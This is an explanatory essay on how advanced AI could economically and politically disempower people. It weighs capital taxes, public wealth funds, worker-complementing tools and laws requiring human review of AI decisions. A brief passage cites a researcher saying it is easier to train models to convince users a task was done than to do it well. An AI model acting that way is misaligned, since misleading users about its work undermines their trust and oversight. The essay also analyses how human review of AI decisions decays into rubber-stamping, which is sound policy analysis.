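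Suppose that after the AI's own spending, its capital grows from 1,000 to 1,200 in a year. A 4% tax on that capital takes 48 and leaves 1,152, while a 10% tax takes 120 and leaves 1,080. Capital grows more slowly under the higher tax, so after about 15 years the lower tax raises more money every year. Under other assumptions about how people value later income, the best rate rises to about 11%.

People could become very rich under this arrangement, but they would be living on 4% of a stock and would not direct the other 96%. They would be relatively disempowered even if the tax worked perfectly. The model also depends on a state that can collect the tax from an entity that owns everything else, and people may have lost that ability by then.

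#### Can a government keep its word?

Governments also have trouble making credible promises about capital taxes. As Hemel (2024) describes in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, standard theory puts the best tax rate on capital at zero before anyone has saved, because a tax would discourage saving, and at 100% once people have finished saving, because a tax can no longer change their decisions. Real governments are always between these two points. Owners of AI companies may doubt any promise of moderate taxes, and citizens have equal reason to doubt any promise of permanent payments.

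Trammell and Patel are more optimistic about the politics, at least while democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep large earnings to reward hard work, and voters tend to regard income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than pay. They favour taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones. People seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves, so such a tax would probably discourage saving less than other taxes would.

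Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, examines two of their claims: that labour's share will fall to zero, and that a global progressive capital tax is then essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. He found it hard to keep track of the argument's separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who bears a tax. The case for a capital tax depends on all the answers, which is a good reason not to rely on that tax alone. If equipment wears out quickly, for instance, owners have to keep reinvesting to maintain what they have, and their wealth grows more slowly than the headline return suggests.

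### Cash payments and public funds

A universal cash payment is the quickest way to restore people's spending power. It would also restore some explicit influence, because people could again choose which firms to buy from and boycott the ones they disliked. But it would not make people needed, because although firms would still want their business, the state would be supplying the money. Whether such a state would still answer to its citizens is a separate problem.

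David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the original paper on gradual disempowerment, told Rob Wiblin in an interview that living on a basic income would also set people against one another. At present, one person earning more does not usually make others poorer. If everyone lives on a fixed amount of public money, a larger payment for one group means less for another, so each has a reason to argue that the other's way of life deserves less support. Duvenaud conceded that the argument is not decisive, since people could also campaign together for a larger total. An equal payment set by a simple rule would give people less to argue about than one that varied with need or merit, though people with disabilities might then receive too little.

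A public wealth fund buys or receives shares in companies, holds them on everyone's behalf and pays out some of the returns. Korinek and Lockwood value such funds as insurance, because the shares would probably gain value if AI transformed the economy, just as wages and wage tax revenue fell. If AI disappoints, the shares would earn modest returns, but wages would still support most people. Starting early would help the fund buy at the best price, before other investors expect AI to transform the economy. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, observes that governments have sometimes been late to adapt their taxes to major economic shifts. In July 2026, hundreds of economists urged immediate action on AI's economic effects, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*.

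A government can cut a dividend when its budget is short, as Alaska did in 2016. The state puts part of its oil income into the Alaska Permanent Fund, and since 1982 it has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, but the dividend formula is only an ordinary law. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker used a veto to cut the 2016 dividend to $1,022 per person, about half of what the formula would have given, although the fund still held more than $50 billion. A state senator sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto, ruling that the dividend has to compete for money in the annual budget like any other programme.

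Alaska's constitution protected the fund but not the dividend paid from it. Alaskans could still vote, and they liked the dividend, but it competed with schools and other public services for money. A country that lost its wage taxes would face a much larger shortfall, and its AI fund would be the obvious source of money to cover it. Writing the payment into the constitution would make cuts harder, but it would also bind the government in an emergency and would still depend on officials obeying the courts.

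Company promises are weaker still. Under a windfall clause, an AI company commits in advance to share exceptional profits. Korinek and Lockwood classify these commitments as voluntary. A company might make one sincerely, then find when the profits arrive that its investors want them or that it needs the money to keep up with competitors. A contract that outsiders could enforce would make the promise harder to break, but someone would still have to take a very rich company to court.

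### Why a fixed stake shrinks

Universal basic capital would give shares directly to individuals. The former bus driver would own part of the AI economy, and officials could not cut the dividend by leaving it out of the annual budget, but it would be difficult for the driver to keep the shares.

If household wealth and AI capital both start at 100, and household wealth grows 3% a year after spending while AI capital grows 20%, then after 20 years households have about 181 and AI capital has reached 3,834. Households are 81% richer, but their wealth has fallen from 100% of AI capital to 4.7%. These growth rates are assumptions, and a 20% rate might not last, but a smaller gap would only take longer to produce the same result.

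Owning AI shares doesn't solve the problem if people have to live on the income from them. Take a family with no wages and $200,000 in AI shares that return 20% a year. It receives $40,000, spends $34,000 and reinvests $6,000, so its stake grows by 3%. An investor with $200 million in the same shares receives $40 million, spends $2 million and reinvests the rest, so that stake grows by 19%. The investor starts with 1,000 times as much as the family and has about 18,000 times as much after 20 years, even though both held the same shares and paid no tax. By then the family lives comfortably on over $60,000 a year but has lost almost all its influence over the economy.

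A public fund's share of ownership also shrinks if it pays out too much of its returns. If the fund earns 20% a year and pays out a quarter of that, it grows by 15% a year, and over 20 years its holdings halve relative to those of owners whose wealth grows by 19% a year. A fund has to choose between generous dividends now and a lasting share of ownership, and voters without wages would understandably press for dividends.

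Another reason Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen is that the rich can earn higher returns. Private companies held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today, and ordinary savers have little access to them while they are growing fastest. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, they suggest that income inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of, say, 0.95. The coefficient runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. The US figure before redistribution is 0.42, and the highest any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

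They also suggest remedies other than taxes. Governments could make it easier for small savers to pool their money and invest as large investors do, or push fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public. They could also require the rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, and stop poorer people from spending assets that they and their heirs will always need. This last idea addresses a weakness of universal basic capital, which is that someone who has lost a job may have to sell the shares to pay for food or housing. But it gives the state a say over what people do with their own property. If the former bus driver cannot sell or vote the shares, and can spend only what an official allows, the shares are close to a cash payment.

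Giving people compute, the processing power that AI runs on, could let them run an AI for their own purposes or rent the capacity out. Chips become obsolete quickly, so people would need a new allowance every year or so. Most would also have to leave the hardware in somebody else's data centre, and the operator could cut them off far more easily than a company can cancel its shareholders' shares. A compute allowance would add most to people's influence if it came with legal access to several competing operators.

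### Would property rights protect the owners?

All these ownership schemes assume that courts will keep enforcing people's claims. Wiblin put the optimistic case to Duvenaud that if people own the AI systems, they will receive the profits and should become richer and more powerful than ever.

Duvenaud replied with the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. He suggested tentatively that they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer. He also cited kings, who once owned everything and became figureheads with very little freedom to act.

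The two examples call for different defences. In Duvenaud's account, the aristocrats lost out because they held the wrong assets, not because anyone confiscated their estates. A family today whose only wealth is a house in Kansas City is in a similar position. Diversification is a good answer to that problem. An aristocrat with shares in every mill and railway would have prospered along with the industrialists, and a broad index fund would give its holders a stake in many of the companies that build or use AI, though not in the private ones. Diversification does not address the danger shown by the kings, which is that people can keep title to something long after others have begun to run it and decide what it pays.

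Owners in a mostly automated economy could be in that position. Duvenaud imagines a small group of people who formally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's economy, but produce nothing and do not understand how it works. This might be pleasant at first, but once growth made land or energy scarce, people would have to compete with machines for them, and governments might come to see an acre that housed one family as a waste. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version without confiscation, in which AI systems use the resources more efficiently and bid up their price until people cannot afford necessities. A portfolio that included land and energy would protect its holders against rising prices, but not against a government unwilling to honour their claims.

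Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* reports a related doubt from the technology analyst Ben Thompson. He finds it contradictory to imagine that AI can do everything but property law stays the same, and considers an AI catastrophe more likely than a world in which a few families hoard all the capital. He also notes that after farm work declined, people found new things to do that others valued. If he is right about property, both the investor with $200 million and the family with $200,000 are less secure than Trammell and Patel suppose.

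Duvenaud himself calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the argument and thinks it plausible that people could collect a small share forever. Ordinary holders would also have powerful allies, since the largest owners would depend on the same courts and would have reason to resist a government that began seizing shares. But large owners could support property rights in general while backing non-voting shares for everyone else, or fees that gradually shrank small accounts. Shared ownership is therefore better protection than a cash payment, particularly if people hold voting shares through institutions that can afford lawyers. It would still depend on the legal system, which people would need some other way to influence.

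### Capital that moves and people left outside

Owners can also avoid an AI tax by investing elsewhere. Trammell and Patel observe that people care much more about where they live than about where their capital is, so capital moves more easily than workers do. They expect full automation to make capital even more mobile. A robot factory that needs no local workforce can operate almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or in space.

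Owners can shift capital abroad by putting their new investment there, without shipping any machines. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor earns a 5% return and redirects the profits to the low-tax country, that country will have twice as much capital as the other after around a decade. At a 20% return this takes a little over two years, and at 100% less than a year. Fast growth would therefore leave governments less time to notice that their tax was driving investment away.

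A tax on spending is harder to avoid by moving factories abroad, since a government can collect it where people live. Land and other natural resources can't be moved abroad either, but Trammell and Patel estimate that they account for only about 5% of global income, which limits how much a tax on them can raise. They think countries would have to tax capital together to curb the concentration of ownership itself. This is a coordination problem, and a tax haven that attracted enough robot factories might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

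National dividends also leave out most of the world. If an American company's AI replaces call-centre workers in Manila, a US wealth fund might pay Americans who lost nothing, but not the Filipino workers. The Philippine government could tax the workers' spending, but they would have less to spend, and it would have little claim on the company's profits. Over the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest by combining imported equipment with labour they were using poorly. Trammell and Patel expect this catching up to end when machines can do the work, leaving countries' relative incomes roughly in proportion to the capital they start with. Few poorer countries could rely on natural resources instead, partly because foreigners own so much of those resources, including about half in South Africa. Redistribution between countries would then be more valuable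 than it is today, but Trammell and Patel call hoping for it even more utopian than hoping for a global capital tax.

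## Keeping human work valuable

Taxes and dividends would support people whose work was no longer needed, while another proposal aims to keep their work valuable. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) is named for the way AI weakens powerful institutions' reasons to care about people. It proposes that developers build and spread AI that makes workers more productive without making them unnecessary, for as long as that remains possible.

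This remedy acts directly on implicit influence, so it protects people only while they are really needed. Its value depends on how long developers could prolong that period and what people could do with the time.

### Tools that leave people a part

Economists call a tool a complement if it makes a worker's labour more valuable and a substitute if it replaces that labour. Software that warns a bus driver about ice is a complement, and a self-driving bus is a substitute. Drago and Laine point out that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything a person can, is a substitute by definition. Setting goals, understanding a situation, planning and acting are separable abilities, so Drago and Laine would rather developers built AI systems that supply some of them and left the rest to people. For instance, AI might forecast passenger numbers and draft the timetable, while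 a dispatcher decides what to do when a bridge closes.

Such teams would compete better if people and AI could exchange information faster, so Drago and Laine recommend better interfaces, augmented reality and eventually non-invasive links between brain and computer. Developers train their models to score well on benchmarks, so Raymond Douglas, a co-author of the original paper on gradual disempowerment, proposes benchmarks that score a person and an AI working together (*Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, 2025). He says developers neglect this because tests with real users are expensive, and because it is harder to train a model to ask a question at the right moment than to convince users it has done what they wanted.

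Drago and Laine also want people and small firms to be able to fine-tune models easily, by training them further on a small set of examples. They draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is unwritten and local, so no central planner can collect it. A dispatcher may know which streets flood first and which drivers can cope with a late change. If she fine-tunes a model on that knowledge, she can use the model across the whole network, and the company has more reason to employ her.

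But fine-tuning also records what the dispatcher knows. If the company owns the adapted model, it can keep her knowledge and dismiss her. Drago and Laine recognize this danger, and want people to control their own data and avoid selling it cheaply and irreversibly. The technology alone would not protect the dispatcher, who would also have to win a property right from her employer.

Drago and Laine do not present any of this as permanent. In their first stage, people and AI work together for as long as possible, while many people acquire savings, skills, data and shares in AI businesses, and voters have time to understand what is happening. In the second, human labour is rarely competitive, and people mainly own things, set goals and delegate work, partly through AI representatives. Drago and Laine fear that the public could both notice full automation and undergo it within a single election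 cycle. They cite Russia's rapid privatisation after communism, when a few oligarchs bought up the country's resources before most people could establish themselves in the new economy.

For the first stage to spread ownership widely, ordinary people must be able to afford good AI. Drago and Laine worry that a system able to do most of a skilled job might cost about $20,000 a year. A company would gladly pay that to replace an employee, but few individuals could afford it to assist themselves. The heaviest users already exceed that amount. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's own use of coding agents, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. If output depends on such spending, people who start with large budgets will gain most from the joint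 period. Drago and Laine also expect AI tools to widen the gap between the most successful workers and everyone else.

The same report exposes a deeper difficulty, which is that a tool can keep people in the loop while reducing how many are there. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer to one question was 40% of their team's headcount. In another internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The agent complements the researcher who directs it but replaces an engineer whom that researcher would otherwise have wanted on the team.

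### Would firms build these tools anyway?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the proposal would achieve much. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse"* (Greenblatt, 2025), he objects that the economy already contains "huge incentives" to make people who work with AI more productive, so a few more people pursuing that goal would add little. Better tools might also shorten the period they are supposed to extend. In a discussion with Douglas, he argues that the most effective way to make a model more helpful to people is probably to make it more capable in general, and that useful products attract more investment to AI. He does not consider Cursor, a coding tool that left the programmer in charge, a positive development, although Drago and Laine had praised it as evidence that tools that complement workers can succeed in the market.

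Events since then fit his worry but do not prove it. Infobae reports that by October 2026, each OpenAI researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Programmers' enthusiasm for AI assistance did not keep the assistants from taking on whole tasks.

Laine replied that the direction of technology is less fixed than Greenblatt assumes. He thinks culture and past choices account for closer to 50% than 5% of the race towards autonomous agents, because the leading companies are acting on particular beliefs about AGI. He thinks interfaces are especially open to influence, and that computers would be much worse to use today if Steve Jobs had never lived. On this view, strong demand for productive workers does not determine which products appear, and a few committed developers could change what everybody else copies.

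Laine accepts that uplift matters less if AI advances very quickly at the end, since public debate cannot be sped up much. But people's ability to gain wealth and power with AI would also grow faster, so they might accomplish a great deal in the last year of human labour. He also considers the intelligence curse narrower than gradual disempowerment, which includes subtle cultural drift. Even if his proposal worked perfectly, it would leave much of the cultural loop intact.

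Douglas gave Greenblatt a different answer. There may be a period when AI is more capable than a person but a person with AI is more capable still. He thinks this would be a crucial time for useful work, so he wants the period to start sooner and end later. He also suspects that companies aim for general agents because they are an easy and natural target, and that a clear alternative would draw some investment away. He admits this could backfire, just as more efficient steam engines increased total demand for coal. He concedes that the work makes the problem worse in some respects, but guesses that any solution will need it.

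One participant in these discussions objected that a firm gains almost nothing from automating 90% of a job. If driving software handles nearly every situation on a route but needs a person for the rest, the company still pays a driver for the full shift. Once the software can handle the rest too, the company saves the entire wage. Firms therefore have a far stronger motive to finish automating a job than to improve how people and software work together, and the driver's job may look secure until shortly before it disappears.

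None of them has measured how much effort a campaign would redirect towards complements and how much it would add to AI development. Greenblatt's objection is strongest against productivity tools like Cursor, which investors will fund without encouragement. It is weaker against benchmarks for human–AI teams or ways for employees to keep control of their knowledge, because companies have much less reason to pay for those.

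### How long the joint period might last

Drago and Laine thought there was time, based on METR's measurements of task horizons. An AI system's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it should complete four times out of five. Drago and Laine wrote in 2025 that, on current trends, AI was almost seven years from a one-month horizon at this reliability and almost nine years from a one-year horizon. The gap between these estimates implies that they expected the horizon to double roughly every seven months.

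The horizon has since grown considerably. Blockchain News puts the 80% figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, and METR added an early version of that model to its chart in May 2026. A working month of about 160 hours is 52 times as long, or 5.7 doublings away. That would take 23 months if each doubling takes four months, close to the more recent pace, and 40 months if each takes seven. Reaching a calendar month of 720 hours would take 7.9 doublings.

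The table also includes a much lower starting point. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from OpenAI's published data that the company's agents reach 80% success only on real tasks of about 16 minutes.

| Starting point | Length of the month | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 h 06 min on METR's tasks, May 2026 | 160 hours | 23 months (spring 2028) | 40 months (autumn 2029) |
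| 3 h 06 min on METR's tasks, May 2026 | 720 hours | 31 months (end of 2028) | 55 months (end of 2030) |
| 16 min on OpenAI's own work, October 2026 | 160 hours | 37 months (late 2029) | 65 months (early 2032) |

On METR's tasks, the estimate of almost seven years is no longer plausible unless progress slows. The calculation based on OpenAI's work, with the slower doubling time, gives roughly the date that Drago and Laine expected.

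The two starting points differ so much because METR's tasks are unusually tidy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, are self-contained, and can be scored by a computer. The people who set the human times also knew little about each project beforehand, so an eight-hour task is closer to a day's work for a new hire than for an experienced employee. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that real jobs involve colleagues, unclear goals and disputes about whether the work is any good.

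OpenAI's figures show the effect of this messiness. Its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and some of that improvement may have come from researchers changing which tasks they delegated. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models. Naam's figure of 16 minutes is also uncertain, because he adjusted OpenAI's result upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. His figure for Google is about nine minutes.

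Month-long tasks are also far outside the range of the data. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 update take eight hours or more. Lee reports that METR's range for the 50% horizon of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 5 to 66 hours. That is a difference of almost four doublings, or well over a year of progress even at the faster pace. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at four hours, which would bring the dates in the first two rows forward by only one to three months.

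The doubling time could lengthen or shorten. Naam finds that the horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI itself. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, the doubling time could fall below four months.

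A one-month horizon would not end human work, because an agent that fails one time in five still needs somebody to catch the failures. But people would have little time before then to build lasting influence. Someone who earns $50,000 a year and saves a tenth of it would have less than $10,000 after 23 months and about $27,000 after 65, before any returns. A typical household could not buy much of the AI economy with either sum. The extra time seems more valuable for politics, since people could use a few years of bargaining power to win rules that outlast that power.

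### Bottlenecks and the wage at the end

According to one economic argument, human work could stay valuable even if AI did most tasks. Suppose fitting a heating system takes ten steps, and AI does nine of them almost for free. The tenth step becomes a bottleneck, because the number of houses a firm can finish depends on how fast people do it. Firms compete for fitters, whose wages rise, and fitters can halt the entire trade by striking. People who control a bottleneck like this have both income and influence.

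The argument works while AI cannot do the bottleneck task. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models what happens once it can, assuming that AI can do any economically valuable work given enough compute and that the supply of compute keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless the amount of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow indefinitely while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds.

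The model economy eventually automates every bottleneck. If one bottleneck were left to people alone, their number would limit its supply while everything else expanded. Each extra hour of that work would become more valuable, until automating it was worth even a great deal of compute. People may keep some supplementary work, because compute is more useful elsewhere.

Workers still earn wages in this economy, but the cost of compute caps their pay. If the compute needed to do a fitter's work costs $60,000 a year, no employer will pay a fitter more than that. People who do supplementary work earn less than the cost of automating it, since otherwise firms would automate it. Restrepo shows that labour's share of income cannot exceed *H* / (*Q* + *H*), where *Q* is the economy's compute and *H* is the compute it would take to reproduce all human work. This limit is 50% when *Q* equals *H* and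 1% when *Q* is 99 times as large, and labour's share tends to zero as compute keeps growing.

Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would be higher than before AGI. He reasons that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a market that uses them efficiently must value their work at least as highly. The proof assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. A zone that had to outbid data centres for land and energy might not survive. The result also applies only to workers' total wages, so some workers could still lose badly.

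The model does not predict how soon this would happen. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers together have about the capacity of 1,000 to 100,000 human brains, which is tiny compared with a population of billions. If AI needed as much computation as a brain to do a person's job, labour could keep a large share of income for decades. But AI may need far less, in which case the ceiling on that person's wage would be low.

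Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) notes that labour's share of income falls towards zero in every canonical model of automation and growth, not just Restrepo's, if automation goes far enough. The most promising way to avoid this would be a lasting preference for human workers as such. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch, for example by giving every patient a tireless AI therapist who knows them perfectly. If the rich instead insisted on human nurses, musicians and waiters, and spent a steady share of their growing wealth on them, labour's share would not vanish. Those workers could have excellent incomes, but they would have limited influence over their employers, who would remain just as powerful without them even if they were sorry to lose them.

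Restrepo's examples make the political problem clearer. His possible bottlenecks include energy, infrastructure, decision-making, national defence and policing, all of which AI would eventually handle. His supplementary work includes crafts, hospitality, design and the work of judges. People would thus keep jobs whose loss would not be an absolute crisis, while AI took over those that a government needs to stay in power. He writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but "in the AGI world, we would not be missed." A general strike would then be only an inconvenience, and people would face relative disempowerment even while earning decent wages.

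Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, summarise two cases: wages adjust smoothly to automation if a shortage of compute holds it back, and abruptly if AI's limited abilities do. In the abrupt case, people who do the last task AI cannot do earn a premium until it can, and then their pay drops at once. High wages in a bottleneck occupation are therefore poor evidence that its workers are safe from automation.

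Ideas are one current bottleneck in AI research. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Some researchers described developing ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant. Those who worked on its later training and safety monitoring still credited people alone. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead over AI for long.

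Human work can also stay valuable because it is cheaper, even after AI has learned to do part of it. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, and measured the budget above which human work was better value. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports budgets between $0 and $3,300. People were still cheaper for larger improvements, although METR's estimate of the cost of human work is very uncertain.

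### Subsidies, tax changes and reserved jobs

Governments could try to keep people in work through wage subsidies, paying part of a worker's wage when AI can do the job for less. If an AI service does a clerk's job for $30,000 a year and the clerk is paid $45,000, a subsidy of $15,000 makes the two cost the employer the same. If the price of the service then falls to $10,000, the subsidy has to rise to $35,000. The state is then paying most of the clerk's wage, and a government short of money could cut the subsidy just as Alaska cut its dividend.

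A subsidy also restores little bargaining power, because an employer whose clerks go on strike can buy the AI service for the same net cost. It does keep people practised, so clerks who still do the work could take over from a failing AI system. A subsidy might therefore be worth paying for skills that a society would need in an emergency, even if it were too expensive for the whole workforce.

Tax changes would cost less. A tax system favours automation if it adds more to the cost of a worker than to the cost of a machine that does the same job. Suppose an employer pays a driver $50,000 plus a 15% payroll tax, $57,500 in all, while an untaxed AI service costs $54,000. The firm automates only because of the tax, and removing it would save the driver's job without putting the firm at a disadvantage. Once the service costs $40,000, removing the tax no longer saves the job. Neutral taxes can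 therefore prevent premature automation, but protecting jobs that machines can do for less would require a levy on automation.

Reserving jobs for people by law gives workers more leverage. If every bus must have a human driver, a strike still stops the buses, even if they can drive themselves. But only the law makes the drivers necessary, and the council could suspend it during the strike. Drivers would keep their influence only if passengers, courts or other unions could prevent that. Douglas considers red tape against gradual disempowerment "basically doomed in the long term" but crucial in the short term, if somebody can identify barriers that are both useful and feasible.

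Restrepo's distinction suggests why it is hard to choose such barriers. A country could reserve hospitality or crafts for people without slowing its growth much, but the workers would gain little influence over the state. Reserving policing, defence or the energy supply would preserve a great deal of influence, because no government could manage without the people who did that work. But these sectors are the likely bottlenecks, so reserving them would hold back growth more and more as AI improved, and rivals that had automated would put the country under the strongest pressure to abandon the rule.

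## Legal limits on what AI may decide and own

Some laws reserve authority for people, rather than jobs such as driving a bus. They may require a person to make or review certain decisions, bar AI from acting alone in a particular field, or prevent an AI system from owning property or being a legal person. These laws apply when a firm or ministry would otherwise hand work over to AI, and are meant to keep people in charge of that work even after AI can do it without them.

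### Requiring a person to review decisions

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits and to notice when it malfunctions. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

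Companies do not have to do any of this yet. The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They chose fixed dates, so companies should not plan on another extension.

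An exemption in the same law may matter more than the delay. The Act covers high-risk systems that reach the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, although a separate rule applies to systems for public authorities. A private bank that installed a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without any duty under Article 14.

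A narrower California law, SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or fire someone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that an employer who relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate its output, and must drop the output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The worker receives a written notice with the name of someone to contact, and can ask for a description of the personal data the system used.

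The duty to check became weaker as the bill moved through the California Legislature.

| Version of SB 947 | When a person must check | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier bill | Whenever the system's output assists the decision | Conduct an independent investigation |
| Later bill | When the employer relies primarily on the output | Conduct an independent investigation |
| Law as signed | When the employer relies primarily on the output | Corroborate the output, if necessary from the data behind it |

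Suppose a warehouse's software recommends firing a packer because her scanner recorded too few parcels. An independent investigation might show that the scanner was faulty, but a manager who only checks the recommendation against the scanner's records will find that they match. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) describes the law as requiring managers to bring their own evidence, but both National Law Review and CDF Labor Law (2026) report that managers may use the data that produced the output. An employer could also claim that the software was only one of several factors, and the duty to corroborate would then not apply.

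The law's larger gap as a defence against disempowerment is that it regulates how an employer decides to dismiss someone but leaves the employer free to automate the job. The warehouse could lawfully replace the packer and all her colleagues with robots, even though it could not let software alone decide that she was too slow. A companion law, SB 951, covers mass layoffs caused by AI, but only requires the employer to disclose more. From 2027, the notice must list the affected jobs and the functions being automated.

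### How review turns into approval

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies. Some forbid decisions based "solely" on automation, some stress that officials are free to override the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". A ban on solely automated decisions is the easiest to satisfy, because an official who simply approves every case still counts as involved. The stricter policies depend on people being able to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green finds that most of the evidence suggests they can't. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems, persists even after training, so making overseers aware of it, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires, may not help much.

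In a randomized study published in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American doctors and other clinicians to read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, look at the chest X-rays, and judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from an ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11. When clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray the biased model had supposedly relied on, their accuracy still fell by about 9 points, and the difference from 11 points could have been due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, cites the study as a warning about overreliance.

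The clinicians were judging written cases with no patient at risk, so they may have been less careful than on a ward. But evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. Green reports that London police officers who reviewed matches from a live facial-recognition system judged them credible about three times as often as the matches proved correct. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes research in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer.

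People do not always defer to automated advice. The same work cites a study of Kentucky judges who changed their decisions in response to a tool that assessed defendants' risk, then drifted back towards their old habits. This would be reassuring if the judges had mainly rejected the tool's mistakes, but people can also override good advice. Human review protects the public only if reviewers can tell good advice from bad.

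Human review of AI decisions can become a formality without anyone intending it. If an AI system is right 98 times in 100, almost all of its reviewer's checks find nothing to correct. Agreeing takes a click, while disagreeing usually means writing an explanation and taking the blame if the machine was right. After a year, the reviewer has more reason to trust the machine, and a new recruit may never have judged a case without it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two studies of people in this position, who answered questions with help from an AI they knew was usually but not always correct. It concludes that giving such people useful assistance is far from simple.

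Better AI also weakens the most obvious argument for keeping a human reviewer, which is that review makes decisions more accurate. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomized trial in which doctors with AI diagnosed patients better than doctors with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. A hospital that cared only about accuracy might reasonably drop the doctor's review. The remaining argument for human review is that somebody must be able to contest and reverse decisions, and a trial of diagnostic accuracy does not measure that ability.

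*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out two conditions for real human control: the system's behaviour must respond to a person's reasons, and it must be traceable to someone who understood the system and could influence it. Having an official sign off on every case by clicking "approve" meets neither condition. Green argues that such nominal review is worse than useless, because it gives the public a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors escape responsibility for harm. For example, a welfare office that wrongly cuts off a claimant can blame the reviewer for missing the error.

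### What review costs, and what skipping it saves

Suppose a lender's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and the law requires a person to spend five minutes on each. That is about 833 hours of work a day, enough for 104 reviewers working eight hours each without breaks or holidays. If each reviewer costs $60,000 a year, the total is about $6.2 million a year. If the lender hired only ten, each would have 1,000 cases a day and less than half a minute per case. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green gives this combination of a tight schedule and many cases as one reason oversight fails.

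The lender could save almost $2 million a year by leaving 33 of the posts empty. The average review would then take about three minutes and 24 seconds, and an outsider would hardly notice the difference. If the lender cares only about money, a $10 million fine for inadequate review would deter it only if the chance of being caught exceeds about 20% a year, because 20% of $10 million is $2 million.

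| Yearly gain from skipping review | Chance of being caught needed to deter, with a $10 million fine |
|---|---|
| $2 million | More than 20% |
| $5 million | More than 50% |
| $9 million | More than 90% |
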